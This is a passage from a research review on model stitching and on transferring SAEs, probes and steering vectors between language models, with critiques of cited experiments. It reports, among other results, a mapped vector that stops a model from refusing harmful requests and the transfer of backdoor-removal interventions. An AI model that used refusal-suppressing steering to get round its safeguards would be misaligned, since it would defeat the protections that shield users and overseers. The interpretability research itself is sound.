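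Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced such stitching layers for image classifiers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used them to test whether all good networks learn much the same thing. They measured the stitching penalty, the error of the stitched network minus the error of network B alone. The penalty was at most about 3% between networks that differed only in their random seed, and at most about 5% between a network trained with labels and one trained without them. It was high when they used the first layers of an untrained network instead, so the map was too simple to make up for the missing training.

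### Two ways to fit the map

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues distinguished two ways to fit $T$ in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). Task-loss matching adjusts $T$ until the stitched network gives good answers. Direct matching brings $T(h_A)$ as close as possible to $h_B$ for the same input, without using the answers. Bansal and colleagues used task-loss matching, which later work has shown can make very different networks look alike.

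Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise ten plain background colours and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They joined the first layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network with a map trained on the colour images, which contained no digits. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. They also replaced the first network with ten clusters of random noise and joined these to the later layers of an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 97% or more from the third block on, although the classifier scores only 76% on real images.

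Smith and colleagues think this works because the inputs form well-separated clusters. Linear algebra supports this explanation. If the ten classes have linearly independent cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{10}$, then for any ten target vectors $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_{10}$, some linear map $T$ satisfies $T\mu_i = \nu_i$ for every $i$. Training the map on the task loss can therefore send the red cluster to where the digit network represents zeros, and the green cluster to where it represents ones. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so the map had to turn a 7 into an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

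A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so a linear map can't freely place a cluster for each token. The objection is therefore weaker for a stitch trained on ordinary next-token prediction, but it applies fully to one trained on a task with a few possible answers.

Direct matching avoids this problem because red images have no digit counterparts to match. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two methods on image classifiers by checking whether each layer was rated most similar to itself. Direct matching always passed this check, while task-loss matching passed 64% of the time for ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and 24% for vision transformers. They also trained detectors to recognise unusual hidden states. The detectors could usually tell the output of a task-loss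 map from the receiving network's own hidden states, even when the stitched network was accurate. When direct matching gave good accuracy, its output looked normal to the detectors.

A harder test was to find the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. Direct matching found it in 66% of cases for ResNets but only 12% for vision transformers, where guessing would give 8%. So even a good direct match doesn't show that two layers play the same role.

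The quality of a direct match also depends on how the inputs are paired. Smith and colleagues had an algorithm pair pictures of clothing with pictures of digits so that the internal representations matched as closely as possible. The stitched network then generated pictures of digits when given pictures of clothing. With two language models, running the same text through both fixes the pairs in advance.

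Failures are harder to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalises errors in directions that B's later layers ignore. The paper proposes fitting the map to reproduce B's later hidden states as well.

### Joining a small language model to a larger one

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps by direct matching between a smaller model A and a larger model B of the same family. They trained two affine maps together on web text, one up from A to B and one down from B to A:

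$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow .$$

For each token, the training loss is

$$\|T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\Big(\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\|^2 + \|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\|^2\Big),$$

with each squared error averaged over the coordinates. The first two terms make the maps match the hidden states, and the terms with $\alpha$ (which they set to 1) encourage the maps to undo each other. The next-token loss plays no part in the fitting, so it serves as an independent test.

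| Models (A and B) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Start in A, finish in B | Start in B, finish in A | From B to A and back to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

The percentages compare each stitched model with the model that finishes the computation. Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the original performance, which is fair for GPT-2 but overstates the results for the others. Starting in the small Gemma model and finishing in the large one adds 0.92 to the loss, which reduces the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token to 40% of its original value. This stitched model is clearly worse than the small model alone.

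The round-trip results in the last column look better, but they are weaker evidence that the models agree, because the training loss directly rewards maps that undo each other. The maps could do this even if A arranged its concepts quite differently from the other model. The GPT-2 result mainly shows that 768 dimensions can hold most of what the larger model's later layers need from its 1,024.

### Moving a whole dictionary

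The two maps also turn an SAE trained on A into one for B. Chen and colleagues map B's hidden state down to A, apply A's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Every step outside the activation function $\sigma$ is affine, so the whole calculation collapses into a new SAE:

$$T_\uparrow\big(\text{SAE}(T_\downarrow(h_B))\big) = \underbrace{P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}}_{W'_{\text{dec}}}\,\sigma\big(\underbrace{W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow}_{W'_{\text{enc}}}\,h_B + \underbrace{W_{\text{enc}}b_\downarrow + b_{\text{enc}}}_{b'_{\text{enc}}}\big) + \underbrace{P_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}} + b_\uparrow}_{b'_{\text{dec}}} .$$

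The matrix $P_\uparrow$ maps the decoder directions up, as it does steering vectors. The transpose of $P_\downarrow$ maps the encoder directions, which are the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, as it does probes. These maps preserve dot products between encoder and decoder directions if $P_\downarrow P_\uparrow$ is the identity, which the terms with $\alpha$ encourage.

The transferred SAE can't use all of B's space. Both of its weight matrices pass through A's width, so their rank is at most 768 in the GPT-2 pair. The SAE therefore gives the same activations for any two hidden states of GPT-2 medium that differ only along the 256 or more directions that $P_\downarrow$ sends to zero. Its decoder directions span at most 768 of the 1,024 dimensions, so no dictionary transferred this way can contain a feature that needs the remaining dimensions.

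Without further training, the transferred SAEs left 39% to 52% of the variance in B's hidden states unexplained, compared with 11% to 21% for the original SAEs on A. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited rank, but that can't be the main reason that predictions get worse. In GPT-2 medium, replacing the hidden states with the transferred SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.96, while mapping the hidden states down to the same 768 dimensions and back raised it by only 0.04. Most of the increase must come from applying A's dictionary to hidden states that still differ from A's own after being mapped down.

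The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training, which can move its features out of the smaller subspace. On Pythia-160M, an SAE initialized with the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one initialized randomly. This figure includes fitting the maps, which takes about 1% as much computation as training an SAE, but not collecting the hidden states or training the small model's SAE. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves.

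### Probes, steering vectors and two kinds of feature

Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and tested them on eight classification tasks. Probes trained on the small model's whole hidden state did about as well on the large model's mapped hidden states as probes trained on the large model itself. The researchers also built probes from 1 to 50 SAE features. Without retraining, these did better than probes using random features on most tasks, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. When the researchers retrained the probes on the same transferred features, accuracy nearly matched that of the large model's own SAE. So for those two tasks, the features had carried over the necessary information, but the small model's weights on them were wrong for the large model.

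To test steering, they computed the mean difference in activations between each of 20 European languages and English in both Gemma models. They moved each of these vectors to the other model and counted how often that model answered English prompts in the intended language. It almost never did so without steering. The selected results show that the transfer was uneven.

| Language | 2B with its own vector | 2B with the 9B model's vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B model's vector |
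|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

The most informative failure is the vector that makes a model write Greek. Each model has one, but the small model's vector hardly works in the large model. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better, and Chen and colleagues had fitted the maps on web text that is mostly English. The map may be inaccurate for Greek text, or the models may represent Greek differently. Refitting the map on text that includes Greek would help distinguish these explanations.

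The French row shows why a model's own vector can be a poor benchmark. The large model's own vector almost never worked, but the small model's vector worked 69% of the time. The large model can evidently be steered into French, so the problem was the vector estimated from its own hidden states.

To see which SAE features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but have unrelated meanings. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version of a sentence and semantic otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list is structural, while one for food is semantic. They measured whether each feature contributed to the same next-token predictions before and after the transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all.

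The way the maps are fitted may be part of the reason. Structural features are active more often, so they contribute more to the squared error, and fitting reduces their errors first. The classification is also noisy. For example, a feature for the word "but" counts as structural if every rewritten sentence keeps that word. Most concepts that a safety monitor looks for are semantic, so an average over all features is weak evidence of whether a particular concept will transfer.

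### Moving facts between models that share no language

Models in the same family share a tokenizer and training data, which could explain much of their agreement. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) removed both factors in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* by studying small models, each trained on a single language with its own vocabulary and texts. For each layer, they used about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences to fit a rotation from one model's hidden states to another's. On new sentences, the nearest neighbour of a rotated hidden state was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. An affine map had a lower squared error but found the correct translation less often (81%).

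They then used the same rotations, without refitting, to move facts about capital cities:

1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its hidden states at the word "France".
2. The German model reads the same sentence about another country, such as Spain, in German.
3. At the word for Spain, they replace the German model's hidden states with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer to the last.
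4. They count a success if the German model's probability of "Paris" rises.

With 30 countries, there are 870 such pairs for each language. The success rate was 66% to 85% across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Replacing the hidden states with the receiving model's own states for France gave 76% to 98%, the most any map could be expected to achieve. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English hidden states succeeded about half the time, and English hidden states without the rotation did worse.

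Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer separately for each language, which inflates the figures a little. With a fixed starting layer, the German result was 80% instead of 85%. The rotation also did better than the random vectors on six other kinds of fact, but clearly better on only three.

Zhou and colleagues say that the replacement flips the German model's prediction, but their measure requires only that "Paris" become more likely, not that it become the top answer. Removing Spain could raise the probability of every capital except Madrid. The random vectors control for removing Spain, but not for a rotated vector that encodes only "some other country". Inserting the rotated hidden state for Italy and checking whether "Paris" still becomes more likely would settle this. The concern is real, because their own affine map raised the probabilities of both the new and the original capital,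 and often raised the original one more.

Even so, this is strong evidence for more than a shared pattern of similarity. Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotations on averages over whole sentences, and they still worked on single words in a different task. The match seems closest along the directions in which hidden states vary most. The error left after rotation was large, and about 70% of it lay outside the 50 main directions of the receiving model's hidden states.

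### Where transfer between architectures fails

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried to join models from different developers. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are ordinary language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. The fourth model, FLAN-T5, has an encoder in which every token can draw on the whole text. The maps were small nonlinear networks, so even a successful one wouldn't show that a linear map is enough.

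The first test mapped one model's hidden state for a question into the other model's space and checked whether the nearest of 20 hidden states there was for the same question. It was 45% to 50% of the time for Qwen2 to Phi-3, Qwen2 to Mistral and Phi-3 to Mistral, compared with 5% by chance. Mapping from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

The second test inserted the mapped state into the receiving model while it generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than it did the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text did so in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the state for a wrong question. The text was usually only related to the question. For instance, a question about bicycle wheels led to text about how many legs animals have. Both attempts to insert states into Mistral failed in all 30 trials.

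These failures don't show that Mistral's architecture is the obstacle. The experiment replaced only one hidden state, at one layer and at the last token of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar replacement within a single model and it had very little effect, so they replaced the hidden states at many layers instead. Inserting Mistral's own hidden state for the right question would test whether the method can work in Mistral. Mistral also differs from Phi-3 in size and, unlike Phi-3, wasn't trained to follow instructions.

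### What a working stitch says about a single concept

If a stitched model predicts text well when its linear map was fitted by direct matching, A's hidden states must contain most of the information that B's later layers need, in a form that a linear map can extract. Bansal and colleagues note that stitching tests this only in the subspace that matters for a low loss.

A working stitch also doesn't show that a map fitted without text involving a concept would take the concept's direction in A to its direction in B. In the shared-plane example, ordinary text includes some French and some formal prose, so a map fitted on it can learn the extra 45-degree turn, and the stitch works. A map fitted without such text would miss the turn, but the average loss would barely change unless the test text contained French.

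The average loss is even less sensitive to rare concepts. If a concept matters for one token in 10,000 and a bad map adds 2 to the loss on those tokens, the average rises by 0.0002. The smallest one-way increase Chen and colleagues measured was about a thousand times larger. So a developer who wants to reuse a monitor for malware requests needs to test it on malware requests, even if the stitched model predicts text well.

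The text used to fit the map should also resemble the text the monitor will run on. Chen and colleagues had weaker results when they moved steering vectors for instructions about answer format. They suspect this was because they computed these vectors at the end of chat prompts, after special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation and don't occur in the web text they used to fit the maps. For a chat model, a developer can avoid this mismatch by including formatted conversations among the anchor texts.

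## Do steering directions work in another model?

A stitched model is a poor test of any single direction because its average loss can be low even when one concept is mapped badly. Steering tests directions one at a time. If a vector that makes model A write French also makes model B write French after a fitted map translates it, the models share something in how they represent French. How much they share depends on what else the vector does in B and how strongly it had to be applied.

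### One transfer, step by step

Suppose A is Llama-3.1-8B, B is Qwen2.5-3B and the concept is French.

1. In A, compute the mean difference $v$ between the hidden states of French and English sentences at one layer.
2. Run anchor texts through both models and fit a map $h_B \approx Mh_A + c$. In a strict test, the anchor texts contain no French.
3. Compute $Mv$, leaving out the shift $c$.
4. Rescale the result, since $M$ may have shrunk or lengthened it. A common choice is a multiple $\alpha$ of the typical length $r$ of B's hidden states.
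5. Add it while B generates text, and count how often B writes French:

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + \alpha\, r\, \frac{Mv}{\|Mv\|}.$$

6. Repeat step 5 with B's own mean difference, with a random vector, and with $v$ carried by a map fitted on shuffled pairs of texts, all at the same length.

B's own vector shows roughly what steering can achieve in B, though it isn't a strict upper limit, as the French vectors of Chen and colleagues showed. The random vector shows what any push of that size does. It is even better to also pass a random vector from A through the map $M$, because $M$ may turn most vectors towards a few directions that B is sensitive to. The shuffled map keeps the statistics of both models but loses the information about which hidden states belong together.

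Results also depend on the steering strength $\alpha$. A vector that seems ineffective at one strength may work at twice that strength, but a large $\alpha$ can damage the text. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare all mapped vectors at the same level of side effects in the receiving model.

### Small models steering larger ones

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that models of the same family arrange their token vectors in similar ways, and that a least-squares map fitted on those vectors can also transfer steering vectors between models. This method takes little work because it needs no anchor texts, but it assumes that the middle layers use nearly the same axes as the token vectors.

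Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an affine map connects the hidden states of models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They fitted one between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of ordinary text, adding chat data for the instruction-tuned versions. In each model, they computed the mean difference in hidden states between harmless and harmful requests, a vector that stops the model from refusing, and mapped it to the other model. The mapped vector reduced refusals about as much as the receiving model's own vector did. But they had only 15 responses at each steering strength, so a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference.

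In a second test, they measured how strongly the large model preferred one answer to multiple-choice questions. Its preferences under the mapped vector correlated highly with those under its own vector. However, a vector with no effect could also produce a high correlation, because the model prefers one answer on some questions even without steering, and that pattern is present in both runs. The squared differences between the two sets of scores were also small, which is better evidence, but testing a random vector would show how small they need to be.

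The formula in Bello and colleagues' paper also has a problem. It defines the mapped vector as $Av + p$, where $p$ is the offset of the affine map, but a steering vector is a displacement, so the offset should have dropped out. If $Av = (1, 0)$ and $p = (0, 2)$, then $v$ maps to $(1, 2)$ and $-v$ maps to $(-1, 2)$, so two opposite vectors in the small model end up only 53 degrees apart. Every concept's mapped vector contains the same $p$, so steering with $p$ alone would be a useful control.

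Their direct evidence that the two models' features are linearly related is weaker than it looks. They regressed the 16,384 SAE directions of the small model on those of the large one, without matching the features first. The remaining error was about 114, which is far below the error for random matrices but about what unrelated directions of length 1 would give. The combined (root-sum-square) length of 16,384 such directions is $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. The large model has 3,584 coordinates, and that many unrelated predictors would explain $3584/16384 = 22\%$ of the squared length by chance, leaving an expected error of $128\sqrt{0.78} \approx 113$. So if the directions have length 1, as is usual, the regression found no relation. This result doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it either, because two SAEs list their features in different orders.

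In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The transfers worked, but mostly through a nonlinear autoencoder. Bello and colleagues point out that the autoencoder was trained on the same data that produced the steering vectors, and that affine maps gave Oozeer and colleagues mixed or negative results. A flexible map trained on examples of a concept can learn that concept's shift separately, so its success shows that the intervention can be transferred, but not that the models share a direction.

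Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used simple linear maps to align the concept vectors of different models well enough to control behaviour. The important test for direction-level universality is whether a map works on concepts left out of the fitting.

### The direction that raises one word

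Murphy and Brostow tested held-out concepts on a much larger scale, using a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a chosen layer $\ell$, let $J_\ell$ be the matrix that converts a small change in a hidden state at that layer into the average change in the model's final hidden states, at that token and later ones. They estimated it from 256 passages of Wikipedia text. If $u_t$ is the readout vector of word $t$, adding a small vector $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the word's score by about

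$$u_t^\top J_\ell\, \delta = v_t^\top \delta, \qquad \text{where } v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t .$$

The vector $v_t$ is the word's J-lens vector. Among all pushes of a given length, the one along $v_t$ raises the word's score most.

The same formula predicts how a push changes the scores of other words. Suppose the J-lens vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "dog", $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "puppy" and $(-0.1, 1)$ for "invoice". A push of length 1 towards "dog" changes the three scores by 1, 0.8 and −0.1. The push's side-effect profile is the list of changes for every word except the target. Across 19 models, the Spearman rank correlation between a model's predicted and measured profiles averaged 0.70, so the approximation is useful even for strong pushes.

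Murphy and Brostow tested transfers between 17 models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. These gave 56 ordered pairs of similarly sized models from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words, used it to map the vectors of 300 other words into the receiving model, and recorded how each vector changed the log-probabilities of 2,499 non-target words. They subtracted each word's average change and each vector's average change, so that a word that becomes more likely whichever vector is applied couldn't create agreement. They then correlated the remaining changes from the mapped vector with those from the receiving model's own vector.

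| Map | Middle layers (53% depth) | Late layers (87% depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation plus rescaling of each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between readout vectors alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The method in the third row closes most of the gap between the plain rotation and the best linear map. Murphy and Brostow evened out the variance along each model's own axes before fitting the rotation, then restored the receiving model's variances. This adds no shear between the models, so they differ mostly by a rotation and by how much they stretch each axis. The plain rotation's rank correlation is 92% of the best linear map's. Murphy and Brostow describe this as recovering 92% of the steering, but it doesn't mean that the push is 92% as strong.

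The last row is close to the idea of Lee, Weber and colleagues, since it ignores everything between the steered layer and the readout. Its profiles are compared with those of the receiver's own readout vectors. Token vectors are a poor guide to early layers, since in a smaller set of models this shortcut fell to 0.44–0.48 about a quarter of the way through the network, while linear maps between J-lens vectors stayed at 0.85–0.86.

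The intended effect is nearly at its maximum, so the side effects are more informative. In the middle layers, the rotated vector made its word the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of tests, compared with 98.2% for the receiver's own vector and 91.7% for the best linear map. The rotation scored higher than the linear map on this test but reproduces the side effects less accurately.

Shared word statistics could explain some of this agreement, since all the models learned from text in which "dog" and "puppy" occur in similar places. Murphy and Brostow tested this with the CKA similarity score. In late layers, the J-lens vectors of different model families had a CKA of 0.78, which fell to 0.72 after removing what word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors (an older kind of word vector) could predict. This control applies to similarity and not to steering between language models, but they did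 compare steering vectors in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Vectors rotated from language models into its image encoder changed the object it named in 87% of tests. Rotated GloVe vectors did so in 51%, and J-lens vectors limited to the same 300 dimensions in 74%, so word statistics can account for much of this effect but not all of it.

The 0.78 agreement is also partly due to B itself, because the mapped vector and B's own vector both act on B, which has its own way of responding to similar vectors. When two models from different families each used their own J-lens vector for a word, their side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. The rotation thus finds nearly the right vector in B, but B's response to that vector still differs a good deal from A's response to its own.

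A rotation can achieve most of the best linear map's effect and still transfer weakly. In Murphy and Brostow's transfers between language models and image classifiers, the rotation achieved 84% to 85% of the best linear map's effect, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors. The first percentage is high because the linear map was nearly as weak as the rotation.

### From words to behaviours

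Output words are a favourable case for transfer because all the models learn to predict much the same words, and each J-lens vector is defined by its effect on one word. Behaviours such as refusing a request or flattering the user don't correspond to any single word.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives a reason to expect a difference. It studies function vectors, which are mean differences computed from worked examples in a prompt and which make a model carry out the same task on new input. Across 12 tasks and six models, these vectors could steer even where the logit lens, which applies the readout matrix directly to a middle layer, couldn't detect the task. Nadaf had expected them to fail there. The J-lens may detect more than the logit lens because it takes the later layers into account, but it averages over contexts, so it can miss an effect that depends on the prompt.

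Murphy and Brostow tested abstract behaviours more directly in an appendix. They computed vectors for seven personality traits in four instruction-tuned models, as mean differences over each model's replies. They then mapped the vectors between models with a rotation fitted on the hidden states of 6,000 single words, excluding the trait names and related words. In all 12 pairs of models, the mapped vectors moved every trait they could test in the right direction. On average, the effect was 57% as large as that of the receiving model's own vector (95% interval 38% to 78%).

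This is the best evidence that the models' agreement extends beyond words, because the map was fitted only on single words, not on traits or full replies. The missing 43% could reflect a real difference between the models, or only the map's inaccuracy on long replies. Refitting the map on ordinary conversations would help distinguish these explanations. We would also want to know whether the vector for one trait changes the other six.

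### Rebuilding a vector from anchor texts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map for each pair of models. They run 300 anchor prompts through every model, subtract the average hidden state and scale the results to length 1. If these are the rows of a matrix $\hat A$, then $\hat A v$ lists the similarity of a steering vector $v$ to each anchor. Kim and Han average these lists over several source models to get a list $c$, and turn it into a vector for a new model with that model's own anchor matrix:

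$$v_{\text{new}} = \hat A_{\text{new}}^\top c .$$

They computed mean differences for ten behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. Between the first four models, the lists for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79. The cosine was at least 0.87 in every pair for refusal, but ranged from 0.41 to 0.72 for scientific reasoning.

These cosines need a baseline, because the anchor lists exaggerate directions in which the anchors vary a lot. Suppose the anchors vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but the cosine between their lists is

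$$\frac{100 - 1}{100 + 1} = 0.98 .$$

Rebuilding the vectors makes the distortion worse. Up to scale, $\hat A^\top \hat A$ sends them to $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$, which are only about one degree apart, even without moving the lists to another model. Kim and Han acknowledge that their formula isn't an exact inverse. The lists in their data do cluster by behaviour, so the distortion can't be nearly this extreme, but the average cosine between different behaviours would show how much of the 0.79 is specific to each behaviour.

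The toxicity and mathematics vectors may represent the genre of a text as much as a behaviour, and different models could easily represent genre in similar ways. For toxicity, the positive examples are online comments and the negative ones are news stories. For mathematics, the positive examples are word problems and the negative ones are exam questions from other subjects. The anchors also include different prompts from some of the same benchmarks, so this is a lenient test of whether unrelated text can align the models.

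Kim and Han built steering vectors from the other four models and added them to Mistral. The table shows how much each score changes when the steering strength increases from −5 to +5.

| Behaviour | Vector from the other models | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak prompts | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench prompts | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
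| Refusal, XSTest prompts | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |
| Gender bias | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Racial bias | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics accuracy | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Refusal transfers best, with 71% to 98% of the effect of Mistral's own vector. The rebuilt sentiment and emotion vectors have about half the effect of Mistral's own. Mistral's own emotion vector made its text more angry than joyful, but the rebuilt one never did.

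Kim and Han count an output as a refusal whenever a safety classifier labels it safe. This slightly inflates the refusal scores for every vector, because harmless rambling would count too. At strength +5, even a random vector raised the rate on JailbreakBench from 33% to 47%. The rebuilt vector raised it to 65%, and Mistral's own vector to 54%.

The native vector also fails in the last three rows, so those rows provide little evidence about transfer. The change for mathematics is near zero, but accuracy fell sharply at both ends of the range, from 64% without steering to 3–7% with either the rebuilt or the native vector and about 15% with a random one.

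### Shorter reasoning in larger models

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) transferred a direction that makes reasoning models doubt themselves less. The direction was derived using Qwen3-1.7B and two trained networks, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that rebuilds a hidden state from the description. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to question its work, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted the next step instead. The steering vector is the average change in the rebuilt hidden states.

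Vitenko transferred the vector to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters by fitting affine maps on text run through both models, correctly applying only the linear part, and rescaling the result. Adding the vector at paragraph breaks cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 35% in the larger models and removed 88% to 92% of the paragraphs that opened with a doubt. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output 4% to 7% longer.

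The savings are similar at every size partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each larger model. Among the strengths that kept accuracy acceptable, Vitenko chose the one whose saving on development questions was closest to the small model's. Computing the direction the same way in both models gives a more informative comparison. Steering the 8B model with a plain mean difference between its own confident and doubtful states saved 26.7% of tokens. Steering it with the mean difference from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, or 82% as much.

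The direction's drawbacks also transferred. On hard competition problems, it reduced accuracy by 7.0 percentage points in the 1.7B model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger ones. This is a limit of the intervention more than of the transfer, but anyone who tested the mapped vector only on easy questions would have missed it. The three larger models already scored 97.8% or more on the easier test set without steering, so it was hard to tell from that set whether steering had harmed their reasoning.

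### Weak and failed transfers

Kim and Han's clearest failure is Gemma, whose anchor lists had an average cosine of only 0.19 with those of the other four models. The cosine was about 0.62 for mathematics, between 0.23 and 0.30 for refusal, and slightly below zero for factual questions and scientific reasoning. One possible cause is a few coordinates with extreme values, which would dominate every similarity to the anchors. Murphy and Brostow found such coordinates in the late hidden states of 7 of their 17 models. Evening out the variances before comparing the lists would test this. If the cosines stayed low, Gemma would be a good candidate for a model that really represents these behaviours differently.

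In *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, Agarwal (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the mapped vectors had the intended effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the models' native vectors, 67.3% for a universal vector and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between mapped and native vectors wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.14$). More worrying, all four scores lie within 5.3 points of each other, and a measure that hardly separates native vectors from the baseline can't show that transfer works. Agarwal also scored each pair at its best positive strength, which helps poor vectors as well as good ones.

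Even closely related models can respond differently to a steering direction. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied a direction for cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy, using 470 test items in 11 categories. The direction controlled an instruction-tuned model but didn't transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length. The pairs had matching architectures (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example), so differences in width or tokenizer can't fully explain the result. However, the direction came from a linear probe, and the best probes are often not the best steering vectors. They also kept its strength fixed. A mean-difference direction with tuned strength might have worked better.

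### How much a working vector proves

Many vectors can steer a model in the same way, so a successful transfer shows only that the mapped vector has a useful component in B. Tuning the strength can hide how small that component is. If the mapped vector has a cosine of 0.4 with B's own French vector, and the rest of it has no effect on how much French B writes, it produces just as much French as B's own vector when applied at 2.5 times the strength. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would typically need about 60 times the strength, so a mapped vector can easily outperform a random one.

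Researchers can't use success rates to distinguish shared directions from shared subspaces either. In the shared-plane example, steering B with A's French vector at 1.4 times the strength produces as much French as steering it with B's own vector, but it also makes the text less formal. A researcher who counts only French sentences would miss that change and report a perfect transfer.

The cosine between the mapped vector and B's own vector is a better measure, but it can be misleadingly low or high. The two vectors may differ mainly along directions that don't affect B's later layers, which lowers the cosine without changing behaviour. If all of B's steering vectors share a large component, vectors for unrelated concepts will also have high cosines.

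Side-effect profiles avoid the first problem because they measure what B does. They can also distinguish vectors that look equal on a single score. In Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko's direction and the plain mean difference each removed about 90% of the doubtful paragraphs at full strength, but one shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the other by 27%.

The most direct test of a shared direction is whether its effect stays specific among closely related concepts. A researcher could carry over vectors for French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, using a map fitted on text in none of these languages, and measure how much of each language B writes under each vector. Each vector should raise its own language most if the models share directions, but if they share only the subspace, B will write Romance languages but often the wrong one. Murphy and Brostow's profiles come closest to this test for language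 models, but most of their 2,499 words are unrelated to the target. A correlation of 0.78 could come mainly from telling "dog" from "invoice", with much less accuracy in telling "dog" from "wolf".

A related check is whether steering causes errors where the model was already right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) takes steering that seems to repair a model's reasoning and applies it to rules that the model already handles correctly. The vector often pushes the model towards the same answer on every question. A mapped refusal vector should be tested in the same way on harmless requests.

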